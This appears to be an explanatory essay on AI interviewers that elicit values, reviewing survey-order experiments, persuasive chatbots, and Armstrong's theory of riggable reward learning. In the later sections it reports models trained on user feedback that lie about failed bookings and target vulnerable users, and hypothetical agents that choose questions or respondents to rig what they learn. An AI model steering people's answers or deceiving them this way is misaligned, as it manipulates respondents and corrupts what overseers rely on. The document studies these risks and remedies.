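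An AI interviewer needs little more than a language model and a few pages of instructions. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes one that interviewed 466 Americans about meaning in life and 422 French voters about the 2024 legislative election. The researchers write a prompt that sets out the topic, the opening question and the style of the interview. After each reply, the program sends the prompt and the whole conversation so far to the model, which writes the next question. This makes it an adaptive elicitor, but unlike VISTA, it follows its instructions without calculating how much each question would reveal.

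Geiecke and Jaravel instruct their model to ask open questions and never suggest an answer, but also to find out why people hold their views and how consistent those views are. They think follow-up questions may help people clarify their thoughts. This is good for the respondent, but it means the interview may change the opinion it is supposed to record.

### An AI interview before or after the answer

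Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether this happens. The team, mostly from Ohio State University and the University of Houston, recruited 2,243 American adults in December 2024. One policy question asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally if they meet certain requirements. The other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. Each had seven possible answers, and the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups:

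- The control group only answered the two policy questions.
- The "why?" group also explained each answer in reply to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- The AI-after group had an AI interview about each issue after answering the policy question on it.
- The AI-first group had the interview about each issue before answering.
- The AI-only group had both interviews without the policy questions.

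Later in the same session, after questions about personality and politics, the policy questions came up again.

The prompt limited the AI to three follow-ups on each issue and prohibited leading questions. It also instructed the AI to find out how strongly people held their opinions and whether counter-arguments might change their minds. Asking about counter-arguments invites people to look for weaknesses in their own view, even though the question isn't leading.

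People in the AI-first group were 0.35 points more favourable to legal status for immigrants, on the seven-point scale, than people who answered before any interview (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). This difference is just under a fifth of a standard deviation, or about a third of the average effect of an anchor on prices. The interview made no detectable difference to views on tariffs.

The AI's questions may not have caused the whole shift on immigration. The AI-first group also began with an open question about the issue, and before the policy question participants were told that they had now "discussed this and thought it through", which may have encouraged more considered answers. Austin and colleagues can't say why only one issue was affected. Perhaps the interview led people to think about which requirements immigrants should meet, and having some in mind made them more comfortable with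 the policy. Among supporters in the AI-after group, 49% mentioned the lack of a criminal record.

The researchers compared people's first and second answers to the same question to find out whether explaining an answer changes it. The table shows how much more the answers changed in the "why?" and AI-after groups than in the control group, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two rows measure polarisation, which is how far answers moved, on average, away from the middle of the scale.

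| Difference from the control group | Fixed "why?" | AI interview after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on immigration | +6 points (2 to 11) | +13 points (9 to 18) |
| Changed their answer on tariffs | +3 points (−1 to 7) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Polarisation on immigration | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Polarisation on tariffs | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

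(The lower limit of 0.02 in the last row is probably a misprint for 0.002, since the estimate would otherwise be far from the centre of its interval.)

The polarisation effect was tiny, although the university's announcement, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025), presents it as the main reason for caution. An average of 0.064 is what we would see if about six in every 100 people moved one step further from the middle and nobody else moved. The more important result is that 13 more people in every 100 changed their answer on immigration within a single session, after an interview meant to find out what they already thought.

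Some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Austin and colleagues leave open whether the quick answer or the considered one is the "true" attitude, and their experiment can't settle that. The experiment also can't show whether the changes lasted, because nobody answered the questions again after that day.

### Giving reasons or talking to an AI

The "why?" group helps separate the effect of explaining an answer from the effect of being interviewed by an AI. On immigration, the single fixed question produced nearly half as many extra changes as the AI interview did, and almost the same polarisation. The estimates for the "why?" group are less certain, and three of its four intervals include zero. Still, the simplest interpretation is that having to give reasons is enough to unsettle some answers, whoever asks. This fits the choice-blindness experiments, in which people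 who gave reasons for an altered answer moved further towards it. However, Austin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Blumenau in which giving reasons had limited effects, so the result may depend on the issue.

The AI interview led more people to change their answers than the fixed "why?" question did, by about 7 percentage points on immigration and 5 on tariffs. With more than 400 people in each group, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. However, people interviewed by the AI also gave more reasons and wrote more than twice as much as the "why?" group, adding 70 words on immigration and 57 on tariffs. No group answered three fixed follow-up questions or talked to a human, so the extra changes could come from questions tailored to each person, from knowing that the questioner was an AI, or from explaining more.

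*Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer, with the same instructions and chat window for both. This design could help separate these explanations, but participants knew which kind of interviewer they had, so a difference could reflect their expectations about AI as well as the questions. If people were also asked for their opinion before and after the interview, the design would show whether an AI interviewer changes people's answers more than a human one does.

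The timing of the interview also affected which arguments people made. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had already answered the policy question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. For 22% of the 41 reasons people gave for their positions, the frequency differed between the two timings by more than chance would easily explain.

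The results probably weren't caused by AI interviewers breaking their instructions. The AI did so in about half of the interviews, but in more than 95% of those it only asked two questions at once. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged the AI for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their opinions in about 5%. The researchers looked more closely and found that many of the supposed cases of pushback were harmless requests for examples. However, they didn't check whether the AI chose neutral questions that, taken together, favored one side.

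Respondents gave little sign of noticing a problem. Their satisfaction was at most slightly lower with an AI interview, by 0.06 on a seven-point scale, even though the interviews more than doubled the time the survey took. Of the 1,057 people who commented on the AI, 470 were positive and 126 had a criticism, and only four complained of bias or pushback. The researchers also made 588 comparisons to look for types of people who were especially affected. In 22 of these, the interval excluded zero, fewer than expected by chance alone.

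### Agreeing with a summary, trusting a recommendation

Asking "why?" lets people choose their own words, but many AI interviewers also summarize an answer and ask whether they have understood it. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested both techniques on 1,800 Americans. One group answered ordinary survey questions about the most important national issue, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. In a second group, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. In a third, the chatbot asked for more detail or a more relevant answer, but only once per question. The survey ran in July 2024 with a chatbot based on GPT-3, which was already an old model.

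The probes produced more detailed and informative answers but slightly worsened people's experience of the survey. The chatbot also erred slightly toward putting answers in categories where they didn't belong, because some people agreed with its interpretation even when it was wrong. The same tendency to agree produced majorities for opposite views about crime. Suppose Ruth says she worries about who would look at the phone records, and an interviewer asks, "So your main concern is government power?" She may say yes even though she was thinking of a jealous ex-husband with a city job. The record then shows Ruth apparently confirming a value that the interviewer suggested.

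The experiment measured whether the chatbot classified answers correctly, not whether people's opinions changed. A person who accepts a wrong category may still hold the same opinion as before. But the error matters just as much to anyone who relies on the record, and asking respondents to confirm the category didn't remove the error.

Answering questions can also make people less careful about what comes next. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the clarifying questions that AI assistants ask before making a recommendation. Each of the 180 participants did three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, and each task came with three fixed requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before getting the recommendation, and the other half went straight to it. In two of the three tasks, the recommendation broke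 one of the requirements.

In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and one clarifying question was whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. A faulty recommendation might include an installer, as the person had asked, but miss the deadline.

People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood by the assistant and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more recommendations as they were, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept mistakes in parts of the task they had answered questions about than in other parts. Their general trust in the assistant hadn't increased, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the change. These effects appeared even though 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare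 options and check details when they work with AI.

The recommendations also followed people's stated preferences, so people may have accepted them partly because they were better tailored, and not only because of the questions. The mistakes were hard to spot anyway. Only six of the 21 people in a pilot study noticed a broken requirement. The obvious danger in an interview about values is that Ruth, after answering a dozen attentive questions, will read the interviewer's summary of her values less critically than she would read the same text from a stranger.

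### Tiring questions before a hypothetical

None of the experiments so far used hypotheticals like those in Ruth's interview. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot put classic hypotheticals to 1,648 people. It first asked them about an unrelated subject, such as music. Some people got easy questions, such as whether they liked pop. Others had to compare a series of artists, each described in terms of the earlier ones ("twice as many shows", "half the pay"), and remember the details of the last one.

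Three of the six hypotheticals tested whether people's choices depended on how the chatbot described the options. Pilli and Nallur measured this effect with Cohen's $h$, a measure of the gap between two percentages. When choices are close to evenly split, an $h$ of 0.2 is a gap of about 10 points. In a choice between two plans, similar to the disease problem in the trolley studies, the effect was 0.21 after easy questions and 0.73, or roughly 36 points, after demanding ones. In another hypothetical, mentioning sustainability made more people choose public transport over a car, and the effect was 0.23 after easy questions and 0.57 after demanding ones. In the third, about restaurants, the description had no clear effect after either conversation.

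The other three hypotheticals tested *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever the question presents as the current arrangement. The bias was strong in two of them, but demanding questions didn't clearly increase it in any of the three.

Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation can make people more susceptible to the way a choice is described, but their statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. For the transport choice after easy questions, they report a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.432, which excludes zero, and a p-value of 0.388, which means the effect could easily be chance. The interval and the p-value can't both be right. If the p-values are correct, the intervals are too narrow, and even the rise from 0.21 to 0.73 could be chance.

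If the finding holds up, earlier questions can affect a later answer even when the topics are unrelated. An interviewer could ask about music for ten minutes, then describe a surveillance scheme in slightly favourable terms, and get more agreement because the respondent was tired. Checking the earlier questions for hints about surveillance would not detect this effect.

### Chatbots that take a side

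Researchers have more often studied chatbots that try to change people's minds, either openly or by choosing what to emphasise. Those experiments give some idea of how much a conversation can change people's views when the AI has a goal.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, studied whether chatbots could change people's views on American defence spending. People rated on an eight-point scale whether spending should fall or rise, talked to one of three chatbots, and then answered again. All three chatbots gave accurate information about the budget. One was neutral, one appealed to values that supported lower spending, and one appealed to values that supported higher spending. The chatbot that favoured cuts, for instance, talked about spending the money on education and healthcare instead.

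Among the 336 people in the analysis, ratings moved in the direction that the chatbot favoured, even though it made no false statements. Some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, with some hardening their original position. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory, and a serious weakness is that they left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, who had lost their connection, exchanged too few messages or not finished the survey. If some of them gave up because they disliked the chatbot's slant, the remaining groups were no longer comparable, and the chatbots may look more persuasive than they were.

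A larger experiment separated the effect of a model's own political leaning from that of an instruction to persuade. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of several kinds of three-minute conversation with a language model, or to no conversation. They chose models whose answers to political questions leaned clearly left or right on that topic. They told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic. Participants, who didn't know the model's instructions, then said whether they supported or opposed a particular proposal.

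Models without instructions to persuade had no detectable effect. People's answers moved 0.2 percentage points away from the model's leaning, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The same kinds of model, when instructed to argue for a side, moved answers 10.6 points further towards that side than the uninstructed ones did. For comparison, one study that Aldahoul and colleagues cite found that the average campaign advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 American elections for lower offices. A vote may be harder to change than an opinion on a policy, though.

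The two experiments measured different things, which may be why this result seems to conflict with that of Austin and colleagues, where an AI with no side to argue for still changed people's answers. Aldahoul and colleagues counted only whether people supported or opposed a proposal, so someone who moved from "agree" to "strongly agree" would not be counted as having changed. People who moved in opposite directions would cancel out. They also combined four topics, which could hide a shift on one of them. Both sets of results fit the idea that a conversation without a goal changes some answers but rarely pushes them all the same way, while a conversation with a goal does push them the same way.

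The goal came from the prompt, which the participants couldn't see. An AI interviewer also gets its instructions from a prompt, so a respondent who knows which model is conducting the interview still knows little about whether it will steer their answers.

None of these experiments compared a neutral set of questions with hypotheticals that an AI chose to change a person's stated values. Austin and colleagues' AI chose its own questions but was not meant to change people's values. Pilli and Nallur used hypotheticals but fixed them in advance. The chatbots that were meant to persuade people could make arguments, which an interviewer limited to questions could not do.

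The effect of such an AI could be smaller than 10.6 points. Wise and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which chatbots persuaded people most when told to pack in information, and a question usually contains less information than an argument. Questions can still introduce some, as when the chatbot that gave witnesses false memories mentioned a car that never existed. The effect could also be larger. Many of the people who resisted the defence-spending chatbots seem to have noticed that the chatbot's values opposed their own, and a series of reasonable hypotheticals gives people much less to resist.

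## When would an AI gain by steering the answers?

The persuasive chatbots took a side because researchers told them to, but an AI interviewer might steer people without being told to. Its questions may favour one answer by accident. Its training may have rewarded certain answers and left it with a habit of drawing them out. Or it may choose questions because some answers make its own objective easier to achieve. Ruth can't tell which is happening, because she could get the same questions in each case. A researcher could find out by changing which answer benefits the AI. If the AI chooses questions to serve its objective, it should switch to questions that favour the other answer. An accidental bias shouldn't change, and a habit should last until further training changes it.

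The evidence is strongest for accidental steering. Pollsters have produced order effects for decades without wanting either answer. Austin and colleagues told an AI interviewer not to ask leading questions, and it still shifted opinions on immigration. Removing an AI's incentive to steer would not prevent such accidents.

### Habits from training

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcing the kinds of reply that people rate highly. If some questions lead to better ratings, a model may learn to ask them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings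 and repeated the process several times.

In one task, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to put people off the trip. For example, it asked whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in that weather, though nobody had told it to ask leading questions. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

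In another task, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The model learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of the total, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random transcripts would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the affected users.

The study shows that training can produce targeted steering, but not that AI interviewers do it. It involved no real people, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and made the behaviour no worse, so the study provides no evidence of a model learning to steer someone gradually over many questions. An interviewer would also have a different reward. If developers rewarded it for confident predictions, as Du and colleagues did with their question selector,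 it might learn to ask questions that make people easier to predict, but that is a guess.

It is also hard to tell whether a model steers people out of habit or according to a plan. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user and was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. This reasoning looks deliberate, but it may not reflect how the model produces its replies.

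### An agent that learns its reward from a person

The case that an AI might steer the answers to serve its objective rests mainly on theory. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes why an agent that already pursues some values while it learns new ones has a reason to manipulate what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens, for an agent that learns its aim from a person and is scored on how well it achieves that aim.

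Suppose an AI will run the city's records policy according to whichever value Ruth states. If she puts safety first (value X), she is easy to satisfy and the AI earns 10. If she puts privacy first (value Y), the job is harder and the AI earns 4. It can open with question A, after which she states X with probability 0.4, or with question B, after which she states X with probability 0.7. Its expected rewards are

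$$\text{A: } 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4 \qquad \text{B: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$$

The AI therefore asks B, even if B reveals no more about Ruth than A does. If satisfying Y earned 12 instead of 4, asking A would earn 11.2 and asking B would earn 10.6, so the AI would ask A.

To define the problem in general, Armstrong and colleagues write $h_n$ for a complete history of $n$ actions and observations, such as questions and answers. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\xi$ is the agent's initial beliefs about its environment, which includes the people it will question. A *learning process* $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ that each candidate reward function $R$ is the right one after a given history. The expected result of learning is the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities:

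$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$$

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change this expected result by its choice of policy. For every partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

must be the same for all policies $\pi$. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. Ruth's interview is riggable, because the expected result is $0.4R_X + 0.6R_Y$ after question A and $0.7R_X + 0.3R_Y$ after question B.

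A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent cannot alter. Formally, there must be a distribution $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The agent's questions then only help it work out which environment it is in.

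Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. What kind of learning process this is depends on what the child knows:

- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. The child can't make "banker" more likely by picking a parent, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
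- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't choose which way evidence about a fixed fact will move its beliefs on average. The reverse is almost true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected result after every history as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of possible environments. The best policy is therefore the same for both.

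An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns one for losing, and it does, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Over many games, the agent would still aim for a white win half the time and a black win the other half, so someone who checked only the totals would not detect the reversal.

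A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose that a banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1, and that asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. Asking the father would be better by 1 point under both reward functions. But a child who knows what each parent will say still asks the mother, because her answer leads to a score of 9 and the father's to a score of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses such an action. With any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would lead the agent to choose one. In Ruth's interview, the AI would accept any loss below 1.8 to ask B instead of A, even if the loss served neither safety nor privacy.

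### Cake or death

In *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong's best-known version of the problem, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should provide cake or death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if it is the right thing to provide. The agent can also ask its programmer first. If it has no idea what the programmer will say, asking is worth $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$ points on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

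Now suppose the agent works out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1 point, so the agent steers by not asking and causes three deaths, which it still values at 1.5 points. The flaw is that the learning process changes the agent's values when it hears an answer, but not when it predicts one.

An AI could also steer the answers by choosing whom to ask. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world with 100 people called Harry, who would all say "cake", and one Gertrude, who would say "death". If death is easier to provide, the AI gains by finding Gertrude and asking her.

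In another variant, Armstrong lets the AI choose its wording. People answer "cake" to a dull question but "death" to a seductive one. If the AI assumes that people are rational, it can explain both answers by supposing that they want death in a world where someone has asked the seductive question and cake in one where someone has asked the dull question. If death is easier to provide, the AI asks the seductive question and concludes that it is giving people what they want. Telling the AI to treat its own questions as special would not solve this, because a spoken question is also a vibration in the air, and people could in principle have preferences about that too.

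An AI could explain Ruth's answers in the same way. It might conclude that she wants phone records stored whenever she has just heard about the bomb, and then make sure she hears about it.

### Would a better model of people remove the motive?

One objection is that only an oddly designed agent would steer the answers. A Bayesian agent would normally treat a person's values as fixed before its first action and the answers as evidence about them, so it would gain nothing from manipulation. If it knows that a seductive question gets everyone to answer "death", it learns nothing from the answer. If it doesn't know that the question affects the answer, it has no reason to choose the question for its effect. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 proposal *Proper value learning through indifference* similarly argues that an agent that manipulates the answers only destroys information about what it is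 supposed to value.

Suppose Ruth already holds X or Y, with equal probability, before she hears either opening question, A or B, and the AI is rewarded only for serving the value she holds. If she holds X, she states it 70% of the time after A and 80% after B. If she holds Y, she states X 10% of the time after A and 60% after B. Overall, she still states X 40% of the time after A and 70% after B.

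| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she holds X if she states X | 87.5% | 57% |
| Chance that she holds X if she states Y | 25% | 33% |
| Expected reward if the AI counts her answer as her value | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected reward if the AI treats her answer as evidence | 5.3 | 5.0 |

After question A, the AI does best to serve whichever value she states. After question B, it does best to serve X whatever she says, because a one-in-three chance of earning 10 is worth more than a two-in-three chance of earning 4. Question B is therefore useless to the AI, so it asks A. Averaged over her possible answers, the chance that she holds X is 50% after either question, so the AI can't expect to raise or lower that chance by choosing one question over the other.

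The first of two exceptions to this objection is an agent whose designers write the update rule by hand, for example by telling it to treat whatever Ruth says as her value. Designers may be tempted to do this because the contents of an input field are much easier to define than a person's true values, as another commenter on the 2014 proposal points out. But an AI can affect what people type. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that earns a reward for granting access to users who enter the right password. If it can also send messages, it earns the most by telling everyone the password.

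The seductive question shows that formal Bayesian updating isn't enough either. An AI that assumes people are perfectly rational can update correctly on their answers to a seductive question and still conclude that they want death. To avoid this, its model has to allow for questions that mislead people.

The other exception is preferences that depend on the AI's actions, which may include constructed preferences. If Ruth had no verdict on phone records until the questions led her to one, there is no earlier verdict for the AI to infer. Question B makes her more likely to hold X, not just to say it. A more accurate model of Ruth would then make the AI more certain that it gains by asking B. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong calls the values of people whose answers depend on question order "underdetermined", and says that asking for their real values is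 the wrong question.

People probably bring some real concerns to an interview even if they form their verdict during it, so the objection holds for the concerns but not for the verdict. How Ruth would react to each possible question is also already a fact before the interview, and Armstrong's map of one-step hypotheticals is meant to record such facts. An AI that had to serve the whole map could not change it by asking B. But someone would have to set a rule in advance for turning her conflicting reactions into one policy. Otherwise, the AI could gain by choosing the rule itself.

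Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when an AI can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He dislikes this at first, so the AI loses 100 points, but afterwards he values each further conspiracy theory at 100. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judging each step by his preferences at the time, therefore gains by converting him if it has more than two steps. Judging the AI by people's original preferences would prevent this, but would also hold them to views they might later have good reason to change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and conclude that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

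### What the person would have said otherwise

Armstrong's 2014 proposal removes the AI's motive to steer the answer by cancelling the gain. If Ruth states X, the AI loses the 10 points it expects to earn from serving X, and if she states Y, it loses the 4 points it expects from serving Y. Neither answer now gains the AI anything, so it has no reason to prefer B. But it also has no reason to prefer a more informative question, and it will still follow the rule for interpreting her answer even if that rule is bad.

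Armstrong and colleagues' later remedy changes what the AI is trying to learn. They illustrate it with an agent whose instructions are in an envelope. The agent can't influence instructions that someone wrote an hour ago, but if it has to follow whatever the envelope says in an hour's time, it can write its own. If it has to follow what the envelope *would have* said in an hour's time had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about the instructions it has to follow.

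The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy $\pi$, and the agent has to learn the reward function that this policy would have led to:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

If question A is the default for Ruth, the AI has to serve the value she would have stated after A. It gains nothing by getting her to state X after B, because that answer matters only as evidence of what she would have said after A.

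To test the method, Armstrong and colleagues built a simple simulation of the career example. A robot on a grid of 12 squares could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It could first visit a parent to ask which career was right, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The default policy was to visit the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table compares an ordinary agent, which adopted the career named by the first parent it asked, with a counterfactual agent, which had to follow what the mother would say. The rewards shown for both agents are based on the mother's answer.

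| What the agent knew | Ordinary agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks mother, then takes money | 9.5 | Takes money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes money without asking | −0.1 | Takes stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks mother | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, but either career is possible | Asks father | 5.2 | Asks father | 5.2 |

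When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and took the money. It credited itself with 4.9 points because, without an answer, it still counted both careers as equally likely to be right. The agent in *Cake, or death!* does the same.

The experiment shows that a simple learning program does find these strategies. But the researchers scored both agents by the answer that the counterfactual agent had to follow, so its advantage was built in. The result is not evidence of how people or language models would behave.

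In practice, the AI would have to predict answers to questions it never asked. This is hard with people because asking Ruth question B may change her answer to question A. Designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" precisely enough that the AI couldn't meet the definitions in unintended ways.

The choice of default also matters. There may be no answer to what Ruth would have said if nobody had turned the AI on, because she might never have thought about phone records. The designers could use a fixed questionnaire as the default instead, but its order and wording would influence her too. She states X with probability 0.4 if the default is A and 0.7 if it is B. Under the remedy, whoever picks the default makes that choice instead of the AI.

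Carroll and colleagues point out two further limits of judging an AI by the values people would have had without it. People lose the chance to improve their values with the AI's help, and the AI may still influence them in ways they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. He would keep the ambition without the AI's influence, so an AI judged by that ambition pushes him into poetry and makes him miserable.

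Such a mistake is hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, because the AI can influence the modifications. To keep the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle the default and the rules for interpreting answers before the first interview, when they know least about what could go wrong.

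## Which safeguards reduce the questioner's influence, and what do they miss?

An AI with no motive to steer people's answers can still shift them. Safeguards against this can change the questionnaire, help the respondent, or restrict whoever chooses the questions.

### Changing the questionnaire

If a pollster shuffles the questions for each respondent, no single order decides the group's result. Shuffling the options within a question works the same way. In 21 surveys that Pew Research Center (2019) reviewed, the order of the options in tick-all-that-apply lists made a difference of 3 percentage points on average and 15 in one case. Like a split-ballot experiment, shuffling also lets the pollster measure the effect of order. But Ruth sees only one order, and her answer still depends on it. The group's result also depends on what the pollster shuffles. If nine cases in ten are about unsolved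 crimes, every order will remind people of crime.

Varying the starting figure has a similar limit. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked 1,494 people in Spain how much of their spending they would give up for perfect health. They first proposed a cut of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random. After a second offer, they asked for the largest cut each person would accept.

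| First cut offered | Average cut people would accept |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 25% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 41.9% |

Averaging the three groups equally gives 33.2%. Using only the two lower starting figures would have given 28.8%, and using only the two higher ones would have given 36.9%. Any of these three surveys would have been properly randomised, and the data can't show which set of starting figures is neutral.

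Burone and Leitner question whether an unbiased "true" figure exists. They estimate what each person would have said after seeing the other two starting figures. In one of their comparisons, they rank one person as better off than another only if the ranking holds for all three starting figures. This leaves some pairs unranked, but the remaining rankings don't depend on which figure a person saw.

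Balanced wording makes neither answer easier to give. If a pollster asks whether individuals or social conditions are more to blame for crime, people have no statement to agree with. But a series of balanced questions about phone records can be one-sided if most of them describe crimes and none describes misuse of the records. People who disagree about the issue should therefore check the whole set together.

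### Showing all the options first

People who don't know that more options are coming may treat the first one as their only chance to support a cause. *Advance disclosure* means telling them about all the options before they value any, while *stepwise disclosure* means introducing each option only when its turn comes.

*Investigating the Characteristics of Stated Preferences for Reducing the Impacts of Air Pollution* (Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas, 2006) compared the two in a study of 188 students in England. One scheme would reduce the harm vehicle emissions do to human health, another would reduce the harm power stations do to plants, and a third would do both. The table shows the median amount students in three of the five groups would pay.

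| Group | People | Health scheme | Plant scheme | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, health first | 38 | £55 | £30 | £77.50 |
| Advance, health first | 28 | £50 | £45 | £90 |
| Stepwise, plants first | 40 | £70 | £47.50 | not asked |

Across all five groups, advance disclosure made no significant difference to the value students put on any scheme. Students offered more for the plant scheme when it came first (£47.50) than when it came after the health scheme (£30), so order may have mattered. But this was the only significant difference in 23 comparisons of the same scheme between groups, and chance alone would produce about one. The study also had no group that knew all the options and valued the plant scheme first, so it can't show whether advance disclosure would have removed that order effect.

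Other studies give the method more support. Bateman and colleagues describe a 2004 study that asked people to value improvements to a lake in Norfolk. People who valued the smallest improvement first, without knowing about the others, gave higher values to it and to the later ones. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) reports a large experiment on improvements to tap water. Telling people about the choices in advance changed the pattern of order effects but did not eliminate them.

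Ruth's pollster could describe the bomber, the prying employee and the phone records before asking her anything. She would still read the cases in some order, but she would know about the misuse before giving her first answer. An adaptive elicitor can't show people its questions in advance because it hasn't chosen them yet. It could show the full list it chooses from, but few people would read all 131 of VISTA's questions.

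### Helping people resist a figure

Warning people about anchors is not enough. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) cites research in which an anchor still influenced people who had been warned which way it would pull them. The paper tests another technique, *considering the opposite*, in which people look for reasons why the anchor might be wrong.

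A researcher took a ten-year-old car to 60 mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth, mentioning his own guess of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Half the experts just gave an estimate, averaging 2,520 marks after the low guess and 3,563 after the high one. He first asked the others what argued against his figure. They averaged 2,783 and 3,130, so the gap was 347 marks instead of 1,043. With only 15 experts in each group, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. This technique, called considering the opposite, had a weaker effect in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024). After a high anchor, it lowered some ratings of a supplier by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged.

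The technique can also overcorrect. In a second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues, 31 students estimated the chances of political events, such as the German chancellor winning the next election, after considering a figure of 20% or 80%. Listing reasons why an event would happen raised their estimates, and listing reasons why it wouldn't lowered them, whichever figure they had seen. On average, students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates than students who saw 20% and argued for it. The groups were too small to rule out chance, but the result suggests that listing arguments has its own effect on estimates, which may be larger or smaller than the anchor's.

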